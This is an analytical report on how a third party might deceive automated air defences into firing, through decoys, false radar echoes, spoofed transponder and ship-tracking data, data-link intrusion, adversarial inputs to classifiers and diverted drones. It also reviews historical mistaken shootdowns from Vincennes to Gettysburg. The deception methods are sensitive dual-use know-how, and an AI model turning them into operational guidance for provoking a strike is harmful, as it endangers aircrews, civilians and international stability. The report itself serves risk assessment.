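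The biggest difficulty with committing to retaliate only when attribution is clear is that a skilled third party seeking to provoke a conflict will try to make it look clear. In the code snippet example, only North Korea can produce the decisive evidence, but in reality others can try to copy the code once they learn that it guarantees retaliation. Keeping the attribution tests secret helps only until outsiders work them out by trial and error.

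Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that both models also assume everyone knows who the players are, as does most other work on conflict and attribution. A defender that does not know an armed group exists cannot suspect it, so more of the blame falls on the suspects it does know about.

The defender in the 2020 model also does not talk to the suspects before it retaliates. Baliga and colleagues note that asking them could sometimes help, even though each suspect would say whatever made retaliation against it least likely. Automated responses usually happen too fast for the defender to ask.

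The 2020 model stops at the first retaliation, so it cannot show whether a war follows. According to the paper that introduced it, misattribution might limit escalation, because a framed state that cannot tell who retaliated against it may not strike back. This is more plausible when the retaliation is a cyberattack than when it is a missile or a shell, which the framed state can often trace to the country that fired it.

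## How hard it is to deceive the sensors behind an automated defence

In the break-even example, the catalyst had an illustrative 60 percent chance of setting off an automated rule. The real chance depends on how easily an outsider can get false information into a defence and keep it convincing until a weapon fires. Armed forces have been deceiving radars since the Second World War, mostly to hide an attack or to make the enemy waste missiles. A catalyst instead needs the deception to cause a shot that sets two other parties against each other.

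### From an echo to a decision to fire

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. The pulses travel at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after a time *t* comes from an object at a distance of *ct*/2. A delay of a thousandth of a second means the object is 150 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the object's bearing, and the change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching.

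A single echo could be a bird or electrical noise, so the computer does not open a track at once. It predicts where a real object would be on the next sweep and checks for another echo close to that point. If random noise has a 1 percent chance of appearing there on each sweep, the chance of it doing so three times in a row is one in a million. The test removes almost all noise, but it is much less effective against someone who can place a false echo at each predicted point.

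The computer then classifies the track, as in the Northland example. It uses the track's speed, height and heading and any friendly identification signal, and may also use the strength of the echo, civilian position broadcasts, flight plans and reports from other radars on the same network. In some newer systems, a classifier trained on examples replaces some of the written rules.

False information can enter at any of these points. A third party might fly a real object that resembles something else, transmit false echoes, broadcast a false name or position, break into the network, or design an input that the classifier misclassifies.

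### Decoys

A deceiver needs the least access when using a decoy, because the radar detects a real object. The deceiver only has to launch it within the radar's view.

On 9 June 1982 Israel flew decoys and drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, where Syria had 19 surface-to-air missile batteries. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the decoys, which revealed the radars' positions and left launchers empty. Israeli forces destroyed most of the batteries within hours. Israel had deliberately provoked an air defence into firing, as a catalyst would want to. But people decided to fire, the two countries were already fighting, and Israel had no need to hide who had sent the decoys.

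Russia has used decoys on a much larger scale since 2024. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back towards their source, so that a light, cheap drone looks enough like an armed Shahed for a defence to treat it as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, has put the share at about 40 percent.

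Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors such as the Sting, a drone that costs about $2,500. These make it affordable to shoot at nearly everything, which helps in a war but could be a drawback on a tense border, because a crew with a few hundred cheap drones has much less reason to check a target before firing than a crew with two missiles left.

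A crew cannot safely ignore anything it recognizes as a decoy, because the decoy may be armed. NATO jets shot down a Gerbera decoy drone over Lithuania in September 2026, and the Lithuanian defence minister said it had been carrying an explosive device, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026).

Decoys fail mainly because defences become familiar with them. Maurin hypothesises that a new imitation may work for a short time, until engineers train the defence on confirmed examples and it starts to label the fakes correctly. If this is right, it favours a catalyst, who may need only one success, over an army that has to deceive the same enemy every night. However, a decoy leaves wreckage, and investigators can often learn who built it from the parts.

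### False echoes

On the night before the Normandy landings in June 1944, British bombers dropped foil strips over the Channel in a timed pattern so that German radars would show a convoy approaching a different stretch of coast. Modern equipment can create a similar false target without foil by recording a radar's pulse and sending back a copy after a delay. Each extra millionth of a second of delay makes the false target appear 150 metres farther away.

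The transmitter has to be within the radar's line of sight and match its pulses closely, and modern radars vary their pulses to make this difficult. Large air forces have such transmitters but don't disclose how well they work against current defences. A second radar in a different place is often enough to expose the trick. False echoes come from the direction of the transmitter no matter how far away they seem to be, so the second radar should detect nothing at the supposed position. For an armed group with a transmitter on a hillside, as in the imagined attack on Northland, deceiving the radars would probably be the hardest part of the plan.

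On the night of 16 April 2018, days after the United States, Britain and France had struck Syrian government targets, Syrian air defences fired at an attack that was not happening. State media first said that the defences had shot down several missiles. Hours later a military source told the state news agency that a false alarm had set off the sirens and "the firing of several missiles", as DW's *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack* (2018) reports.

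Speaking anonymously to Reuters, a commander in the alliance supporting the Syrian government blamed "a joint electronic attack" on the radars by Israel and the United States, and said that Russian experts had dealt with the problem, according to Middle East Eye's *False alarm set off Syrian air defences*. A Pentagon spokesman denied any American military activity in the area at the time, according to Radio Farda. The Israeli military declined to comment, according to The War Zone's *Conflicting Claims Swirl As Israel Continues Air War Against Iranian Interests* (2018), but it usually declines to comment on operations in Syria.

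If the commander was right, someone used false signals to make an air defence fire. But the claim comes from a single unnamed source, who had reason to blame a clever enemy rather than a nervous crew. A crew expecting another wave of missiles could have made the mistake on its own. It is also unclear whether a person fired the weapons or the system did so automatically. The alleged attackers were Syria's known enemies, and there is no sign that they wanted to turn Syria against anyone else.

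### False names and positions

Most civilian aircraft broadcast their identity and position through a system called ADS-B, and ships use a similar one called AIS. Neither was built to prove that a broadcast is genuine. As UK Defence Journal explains, any aircraft whose transponder allows manual input can broadcast another aircraft's identity.

A Chinese military drone has repeatedly transmitted other aircraft's registration numbers while flying over the South China Sea. A Reuters analysis published by the Jerusalem Post in February 2026 counted at least 23 such flights since August 2025. A longer excerpt in the Taipei Times (2026) describes one flight on which the drone posed as a British Typhoon fighter, then as three other aircraft within about 20 minutes, and landed as a Belarusian cargo plane. In November it was using the cargo plane's identity when the real plane took off near Belarus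 for Tehran. Some analysts think China was testing decoy methods for an invasion of Taiwan.

A drone could easily send a false Royal Air Force code, but it could not fly like a Typhoon. UK Defence Journal noticed that the aircraft flew at the speeds and heights of a surveillance drone, with no sharp turns or steep climbs. Some years earlier, Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China had accused the United States of similar deception, claiming that American warplanes had posed as civilian aircraft at least 100 times in a single year.

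A false civilian identity normally helps an aircraft avoid attention, so it is more likely to make a defence hold fire than shoot. A catalyst could use one to leave a misleading record of who had flown near a border. Another, indirect danger is that crews who come to expect military aircraft to pose as airliners may trust a real airliner's broadcast less.

False ship positions are even easier to produce, because someone can feed them into public tracking services without going near the ship. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for about 100 warships. That June, false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. Days later HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired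 warning shots. Nobody has publicly established who created the false tracks.

A coastal radar would have shown no ships at the false AIS positions, and no known weapon fires on an AIS position alone. The false tracks were better suited to deceiving the public, or a government looking for evidence of an incursion, than to deceiving an automated defence.

### The network and the classifier

An intruder in a defence network could add, remove or relabel a track without imitating a radar echo. Every battery on the network might then receive the same false picture. But breaking into the network is also the hardest route for an outsider, because military data links are usually encrypted and many air-defence networks have no direct connection to the internet.

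The best-known possible case is Israel's bombing of a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007. American aviation journalists reported that Israel had got into Syria's air-defence network, which it would have done to hide its aircraft, but Israel has never confirmed this. Militants in Iraq had an easier task in the late 2000s, when they used software costing about $26 to record video from American Predator drones. They could watch the video because it was unencrypted, but this did not let them send anything back. Encryption that also authenticates the sender defeats most intruders of this kind, unless they have stolen the keys or recruited an insider.

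Learned classifiers have weaknesses of their own. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes the limitations built into AI systems from deliberate attacks on how they learn or act. An attacker has to either corrupt the training examples or find an input that the finished classifier gets wrong.

Researchers at MIT demonstrated the second method in 2017 by 3D-printing a turtle with an altered shell pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle. They could study the classifier in detail, whereas a catalyst would probably not have a copy of the one in a missile battery. It is also harder to control the radar echo of a moving aircraft than the pattern on a printed turtle. If the deception worked once, engineers could retrain the classifier or check its output against another kind of sensor, but only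 after they had discovered what happened.

Maurin thinks that military deception should now target this whole automated chain as well as the enemy commander, but the evidence for this is limited. In January 2025, at a command post near Pokrovsk in Ukraine, Maurin made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might already have captured. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to check, apparently with a prisoner. The call changed what people did, but Maurin says that the effect on automated classifiers is proposed and has not been observed in battle. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. No public record shows an input of this kind causing an air defence to fire.

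### Drones pushed across a border

Since 2025, false navigation signals have helped send armed drones into countries that were not their targets. Because these incidents involve three parties, they are more relevant to catalytic war than most battlefield deception is.

A long-range drone typically uses satellite signals to find its way. Jamming drowns out these signals, and the drone may drift. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the drone flies to the wrong place while its navigation system shows it on course. Advance's *The War of Hidden Frequencies and the Baltic Boomerang* distinguishes both from a full hijacking, in which someone takes control of the drone, and finds no public sign of hijacking in the Baltic incidents. Drift can easily be accidental, but steering a drone to a chosen target would take planning.

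A drone crashed in Estonia in August 2025. The head of the country's security service thought it was probably Ukrainian and that Russian jamming had diverted it from a target in Russia, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025). The head of Estonian military intelligence said Russia was jamming signals to protect its own important sites and was not aiming at Estonia or NATO, according to TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia*.

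The incidents increased in 2026 as Ukraine attacked more targets in north-western Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers the start of 2025 to May 2026 and describes its count as probably too low. Some of the drones were Ukrainian, some were Russian, and some had come from Belarusian territory.

Ukraine says that Russia deliberately diverted Ukrainian drones. On 31 March, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said Ukraine had intelligence confirming "deliberate and targeted actions by Russia" in all these cases, according to *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (Myronyshena, 2026). Russia's supposed aim was to make Ukraine look responsible and so provoke a political quarrel, not necessarily a war, between Ukraine and its allies. In this report's terms, Russia would be the catalyst and Ukraine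 the framed party.

On 7 May two drones entered Latvia from Russia and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres inside the country, damaging four empty tanks. Sybiha confirmed that Ukraine had launched them and again said that Russia had deliberately diverted them. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called this the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. But Ukraine had an obvious interest in blaming Russia, and it did not publish the intelligence behind this claim.

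Other assessments are more cautious. Estonia's defence ministry said in April that the drones had either strayed or been diverted, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026). *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an analysis by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes claims that Russia systematically takes over drones and sends them into NATO territory as "likely exaggerated". The foundation thinks navigation errors caused by jamming are the better explanation in most cases, and notes that only a few of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia have strayed.

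The Gerbera shot down over Lithuania in September supports the foundation's point. Lithuania's president said that, according to preliminary information, Ukrainian electronic warfare had knocked it off course on its way to attack Ukraine. Ukraine had no reason to send an armed Russian drone into a friendly country, so the diversion was presumably accidental. This suggests that Russian jamming could also divert drones by accident.

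The evidence that Russian interference pushed many of the drones off course is fairly strong, but nobody has publicly shown that Russia chose where they would go. It may have jammed them for its own protection and then made use of the results. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports in *How Russian propaganda created the tale* that Russian media carried the claim that the incidents were a "direct casus belli", or justification for war. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service threatened Latvia, and that Dmitry Medvedev suggested the Baltic states invoke NATO's collective defence clause against Ukraine.

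If Russia hoped to split Ukraine from its allies, it had limited success. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the May strike, and the prime minister announced her own resignation four days later. But Ukraine apologized, and Baltic officials told the Kyiv Independent that they ultimately blamed Russia.

People also controlled the defences throughout. Latvian officials initially said that they had not shot down the drones on 7 May because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 pilot destroyed a drone over Estonia with a single missile, but only after identifying it visually, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). In November, NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026)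 reports that four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons had been moving from Belarus towards NATO's border. An automated defence would have had to distinguish the drones from the balloons.

Drones can also help a third party learn how a defence reacts. *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026) describes an International Institute for Strategic Studies report that mapped 144 suspected drone sightings across Europe between 2024 and 2026. The institute thinks Russia probably used drones to monitor military sites and test NATO's air defences. Some of the sightings may not have been drones.

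### What different catalysts could do

There is no documented case of a third party making an automated weapon fire. This is weak evidence that it cannot happen, because a successful deception might look like an accident and armed forces rarely publish their radar recordings. But wartime experience may make such deception look easier than it is, because Israel in 1982 and Russia in Ukraine could send many decoys, did not have to hide who sent them, and benefited even if the defender's missile hit nothing of value.

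The grades below are rough judgments based on these cases and on the access each method requires.

| Method | Small armed group | Regional state | Major power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical decoy | Plausible if crude | Plausible | Well within reach |
| False radar echoes | Unlikely against a modern radar | Plausible against older or isolated radars | Plausible |
| False civilian identity or position | Plausible, but unlikely to cause a shot | Plausible, but unlikely to cause a shot | Plausible, but unlikely to cause a shot |
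| Diverting another country's drone | Possible by jamming, with little control | Plausible, with limited control | Plausible; precise steering unproven |
| Intrusion into a military data link | Very unlikely without an insider | Possible against a poorly protected network | Plausible |
| Misleading a learned classifier | Unlikely | Possible with access to similar equipment | Plausible, but not shown against an air defence |

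A small group would do best with a real object, such as a cheap drone. It could probably get a nervous air-defence crew to fire at the drone, but would have more trouble making it look like a neighbouring state's missile, both on radar and in the wreckage. A regional state may own the same equipment as its target, which would let it test a deception at home without alerting anyone. Probably only a major power could combine several methods, such as supporting false radar echoes with false reports from a second radar.

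As in the Northland example, all three would also need the shot to hit something the framed party cares about, and it would not care about a decoy. A diverted armed drone can kill people by itself, but then the victim is the country it enters, whose government has to decide whom to blame.

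## What mistaken air-defence engagements show about people and machines

If machines reject false triggers more consistently than people do, the cases where air defences fired at the wrong target should show some sign of it. Investigators have reconstructed several of these cases in detail, including what the radar recorded and what the crews said to each other. Software seems to have been mostly at fault in Iraq in 2003 and Israel in 2018, and people in the other cases, though nearly all of them involved both.

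### Friendly jets that Patriot classified as missiles

Patriot is an American ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly fighters, one British and one American, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, studied the losses and published a summary of its classified report.

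The software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries had no general air-defence role in that war, but they were supposed to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. If the software had labelled either jet an unknown aircraft, the crew would have had much less reason to fire.

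According to the British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They checked the jet with IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends an aircraft a coded radio question and waits for the right coded reply. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew believed a missile was heading for their radar and fired in self-defence. The case fits a warning from Scharre, quoted by Leys, that even a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could fire when people wished it hadn't.

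The F/A-18 was lost ten days later. In Scharre's account, officers saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers readied in case it was real. They did not realize the battery was in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire without a further order.

The Defense Science Board identified three wider problems. The identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The Board cautioned that each incident involved a complex chain of failures and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

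Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But the automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, and in Iraq the nine missiles were mixed in with some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio the Board put at 4,000 friends to one enemy.

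Like any alarm when attacks are rare, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence of an enemy. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, if 1 percent of friendly aircraft failed to reply because of a fault and enemies never replied, there would be 40 silent friendly aircraft for every silent enemy.

A third incident in Iraq is closer to the sequence that worries writers on catalytic war. A Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board adds that the fighter took the battery for an enemy missile site. One side's false identification therefore drew real fire from the other. Both belonged to the same military, which could resolve the mistake afterwards in a way that two hostile governments might not.

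### Machine-gun fire that set off Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome tracks rockets and shells, predicts where they will land, and fires interceptors at those heading for inhabited areas. On 25 March 2018 it fired several interceptors near the Gaza Strip, although nobody had launched a rocket. The Israeli military said the system had reacted to machine-gun fire from Gaza, where Hamas was holding an exercise, and blamed overly sensitive settings. The military does not appear to have published a full inquiry, so it is unclear whether operators approved the launches or could have stopped them.

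If the military's explanation is right, the radar detected real objects in flight and the software misclassified them. People had chosen the settings, presumably because they feared missing a rocket more than wasting an interceptor. That preference is reasonable for a system that protects towns, and in this case the mistake killed nobody.

A few bursts from a machine gun triggered one of the world's most advanced defences, apparently by accident. How little it took would interest anyone seeking to provoke a response. But the interceptors hit nothing, so a third party would have gained little from causing the launch.

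### An airliner that the crew thought was diving

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's newest air-defence system, and was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the data Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered.

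The recordings showed that the aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian code, but several crew members had reported it descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One had also reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That operator may have left the identification equipment aimed at the airport, which the Iranian military also used, and so picked up a different aircraft on the ground.

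The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire just under four minutes after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. The ship had radioed warnings and received no answer. The investigators attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin mentions.

This is the best single case for the consistency argument. The system had the right height and code, and even a simple rule against firing at climbing aircraft that send a civilian code would have spared the airliner. But an attacker could get past such a rule by climbing and copying an airliner's code, and China's drone flights over the South China Sea show how easily a military aircraft can send a false identity.

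The design of Aegis also contributed. The system recorded height correctly, but its large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, someone had to compare successive height readings on a smaller display, in a dark room during a battle.

### A radar that the crew had not aligned

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation.

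Iran's civil aviation investigators described a chain of mistakes by the crew of a mobile Tor missile system. After moving the vehicle, the crew failed to realign it with north, which put its bearings off by 107 degrees. The airliner therefore seemed to be coming from a direction that no departing flight would use. The operator reported a target to the command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required permission, and fired again about 30 seconds later. An Iranian commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

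The Tor in this case had the wrong north, so it would have displaced every aircraft by the same angle. A fully automatic Tor with the same misalignment might have done no better, unless its designers had included a check on the alignment.

A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the shooting was premeditated, but considered Iran's explanation incomplete. It also blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack. The misalignment probably isn't the whole explanation, because a wrong bearing alone would not have hidden an airliner's steady climb.

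### The jet that USS Gettysburg shot down

On the night of 21 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet was preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was there to protect. The two crew members ejected and survived. A year later the Navy released its 152-page investigation report, with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out.

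American jets had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had replied sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts what followed. Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the cruiser came to treat them as incoming cruise missiles. It fired one missile at each within about a minute. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

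U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives three causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the carrier's group. A reader of the summary alone would conclude that the failure was purely human.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's findings that the ship's IFF had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed out-of-date information or failed to match its replies to the tracks on the network that ships and aircraft use to pool their radar data. The data link that carried friendly positions had dropped out repeatedly. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and had restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead might have caught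 the mistake, but it was having radar problems.

USS Gettysburg's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The most damaging problem seems to have been that the people on watch did not know the IFF (identification friend or foe) system was failing. Without that knowledge, an officer may take a missing reply as proof that an aircraft is hostile instead of giving it little weight.

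The investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged the decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and concluded that the captain could have learned of the faults and allowed for them. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and an officer told TWZ that the IFF problem had existed "across the board", not only on cruisers.

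Before the investigation came out, TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described the incident as puzzling, because the jet was on a slow, predictable refuelling mission and the Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis than the Vincennes, with more sensors connected to it. The faults explain much of this. They also suggest that extra sensors protect a crew only if they work or the crew knows which ones don't.

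The order to stop firing was also slow to come. A military lawyer with the carrier's group noticed friendly markings on what everyone had been treating as a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser fired its second missile within about a minute of the first, so a prompt order might have prevented that launch.

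### The shootdowns over Kuwait and near Hormuz

Two more cases come from the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, and much less is known about them.

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait by mistake, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely.

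The phrase "air defences" led many people to imagine a missile battery. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared three days after the incident, and a day after The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed reports that the shooter was a fighter pilot. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with an initial report, said one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted in June that nobody had corroborated this account.

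A video that circulated online seems to show the Kuwaiti jet firing from close enough for the pilot to see the target. If the video is genuine, the pilot could probably have recognized an F-15E by eye, as The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) points out. It was about seven in the morning in Kuwait, so it would have been light. The Aviationist considered it unclear whether the pilot fired on American jets by mistake or deliberately, although CENTCOM has called it a mistake from the start.

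Congressional Research Service figures attribute the loss of three of the four F-15Es destroyed in the campaign to friendly fire and one to Iran, according to the Brazilian report *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). Valduga adds that more than six months later the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification.

The Kuwaiti case is also the only one in which someone has claimed credit for the confusion. In June Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men, their faces hidden, who said they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from two old F-5 fighters. They said they had flown below 50 feet to avoid radar, and that the raid had so confused the Kuwaitis that one of their pilots shot down American jets on their way to Iran. The raid is plausible, since CENTCOM's statement mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft. But the men did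 not claim to have planned the shootdowns, and a state at war has good reason to take credit for an enemy's mistake.

The most recent loss was an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reported that CENTCOM gave its first public explanation two days later, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Pentagon adopted that phrase the same day instead of "friendly fire". CENTCOM added that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had just launched several drones and missiles at shipping and American forces.

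An unnamed American official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It remained unclear whether anything hit it before the pilot ejected (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The military has not explained what the other aircraft's sensors showed or how its crew chose the target. "Incorrect targeting" could describe a pilot's misjudgment, a false label passed over a data link, or both, so it is too early to count this case for or against people or machines.

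### The cases side by side

| Case | What the sensors showed | What the software concluded | What people did | Time to decide | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Iraq, 2003 | A jet that gave no IFF reply | Anti-radiation missile | Accepted the label and fired | About a minute | Software, helped by failed IFF |
| F/A-18, Iraq, 2003 | A jet in flight | Ballistic missile | Made the launchers ready in automatic mode | Not public | Software, with a misunderstanding of the mode |
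| Iron Dome, 2018 | Probably machine-gun bullets | Rockets | Unclear | Probably seconds | Software, on settings that people chose |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing airliner with a civilian code | Recorded height and code correctly | Reported a descending fighter and fired | Under four minutes | Crew, with an unhelpful display |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An airliner on a false bearing | Showed it coming from the wrong direction | Fired without permission | Ten seconds, by an Iranian commander's account | Crew |
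| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets returning to their carrier | Failed to match them reliably with IFF replies | Took them for cruise missiles and fired | Not public | Captain and crew, with serious equipment faults |
| F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | A pilot reportedly shot down all three | Not public | Apparently human |
| F-16, Hormuz, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Another US aircraft targeted it | Not public | Not established |

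### Why the record cannot settle the comparison

In a simple count, people have made more mistaken engagements than machines have. But that count leaves out every occasion when a crew or a computer correctly left something harmless alone, and almost nobody records those.

In 1988, the frigate USS Sides was nearly 20 miles from the Vincennes and also watched the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The captain of the Sides concluded that the aircraft was no threat, and his decision is on record because of the disaster. If the captain of the Vincennes had reached the same conclusion, neither decision would appear in any history. The decision by the Gettysburg's crew to spare a third F/A-18 they had targeted is known for the same reason.

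Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether the count includes occasions when batteries did not fire. Patriots fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of those targets were friendly. Measured against about 41,000 coalition flights, the two losses amount to one in every 20,500. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. On that basis the system's error rate was tiny, and the Board's point was that even a tiny rate would produce some deaths.

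No comparable figure exists for people. To get one, researchers would have to give a crew and a computer the same tracks, including some from real attacks, and score both on attacks detected and false alarms. Comparing accidents is not an equivalent test, because crews and computers handle different tracks. Software may classify thousands of easy tracks and leave the crew a handful of ambiguous ones. The crew would then have a higher error rate even if its judgment were better.

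The Navy found faults across its fleet related to those in the Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, but of the more than 30 Navy warships that took part in the fighting, only the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet. Crews on other ships may have noticed the faults and worked around them, which would be good evidence for human judgment. Alternatively, the same combination of circumstances may never have arisen elsewhere. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

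Whether a case counts as human or machine error is also partly a matter of convention. Military inquiries look for someone to hold accountable, and a captain is accountable for a ship whatever the state of its equipment. With a different emphasis, the Gettysburg case could count as a failure of identification software that a tired crew did not catch. The Patriot losses could count as human errors, since people wrote the software, chose the automatic procedure and left the IFF unrepaired for years.

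These cases are very weak evidence of how a defence would fare against a signal designed to fool it, mainly because none is known to involve a deceiver. The F-5 raid on Kuwait comes closest, but even there the Iranians seem to have wanted to hit the base.

### When machines fail and when crews do

The software failures happened when conditions differed from those the designers or commanders had prepared for. Patriot's automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks but was used when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Iron Dome's settings were chosen for a night of rocket fire. In both cases the software did what it was set up to do, but nobody had adjusted it for what was actually in the air. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, although it accepted that a heavy missile attack would need an automatic response. A battery may therefore need to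 switch modes as conditions change, and someone has to notice when a switch is needed.

The crews made these mistakes when they were expecting an attack. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, Iran was waiting for American retaliation, the Gettysburg had spent hours under fire, and Iranian aircraft and missiles were attacking Kuwait. This pattern is limited evidence that expecting an attack causes mistakes, because armed forces mostly load and man their air defences when they expect to need them, and a crew on peacetime settings has few chances to make this mistake. The Vincennes recordings are more specific evidence, because they show people reporting the opposite of what their instruments displayed, with errors that matched what they feared.

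More time alone does not seem to be enough to prevent these mistakes. The Vincennes crew had minutes, while the Tor operator is said to have had seconds, yet the crew only became more certain of their mistake. The Gettysburg's faults had been building up for weeks. In each case, useful information was available nearby, on another display or another ship, or from someone who knew that the equipment was broken. Isolation hurt the automated systems in the same way. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Tor crew outside Tehran both made their decisions without information from anyone else about what was in the sky.

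In several cases, the people and the software also relied on the same faulty evidence. A missing IFF reply misled both in Iraq, and a misaligned radar would have misled both in Tehran. Replacing the crew with a computer, or adding a crew to a computer, would have changed little in those cases. The Vincennes is the clear exception, because the crew was wrong even though the computer's data were right.

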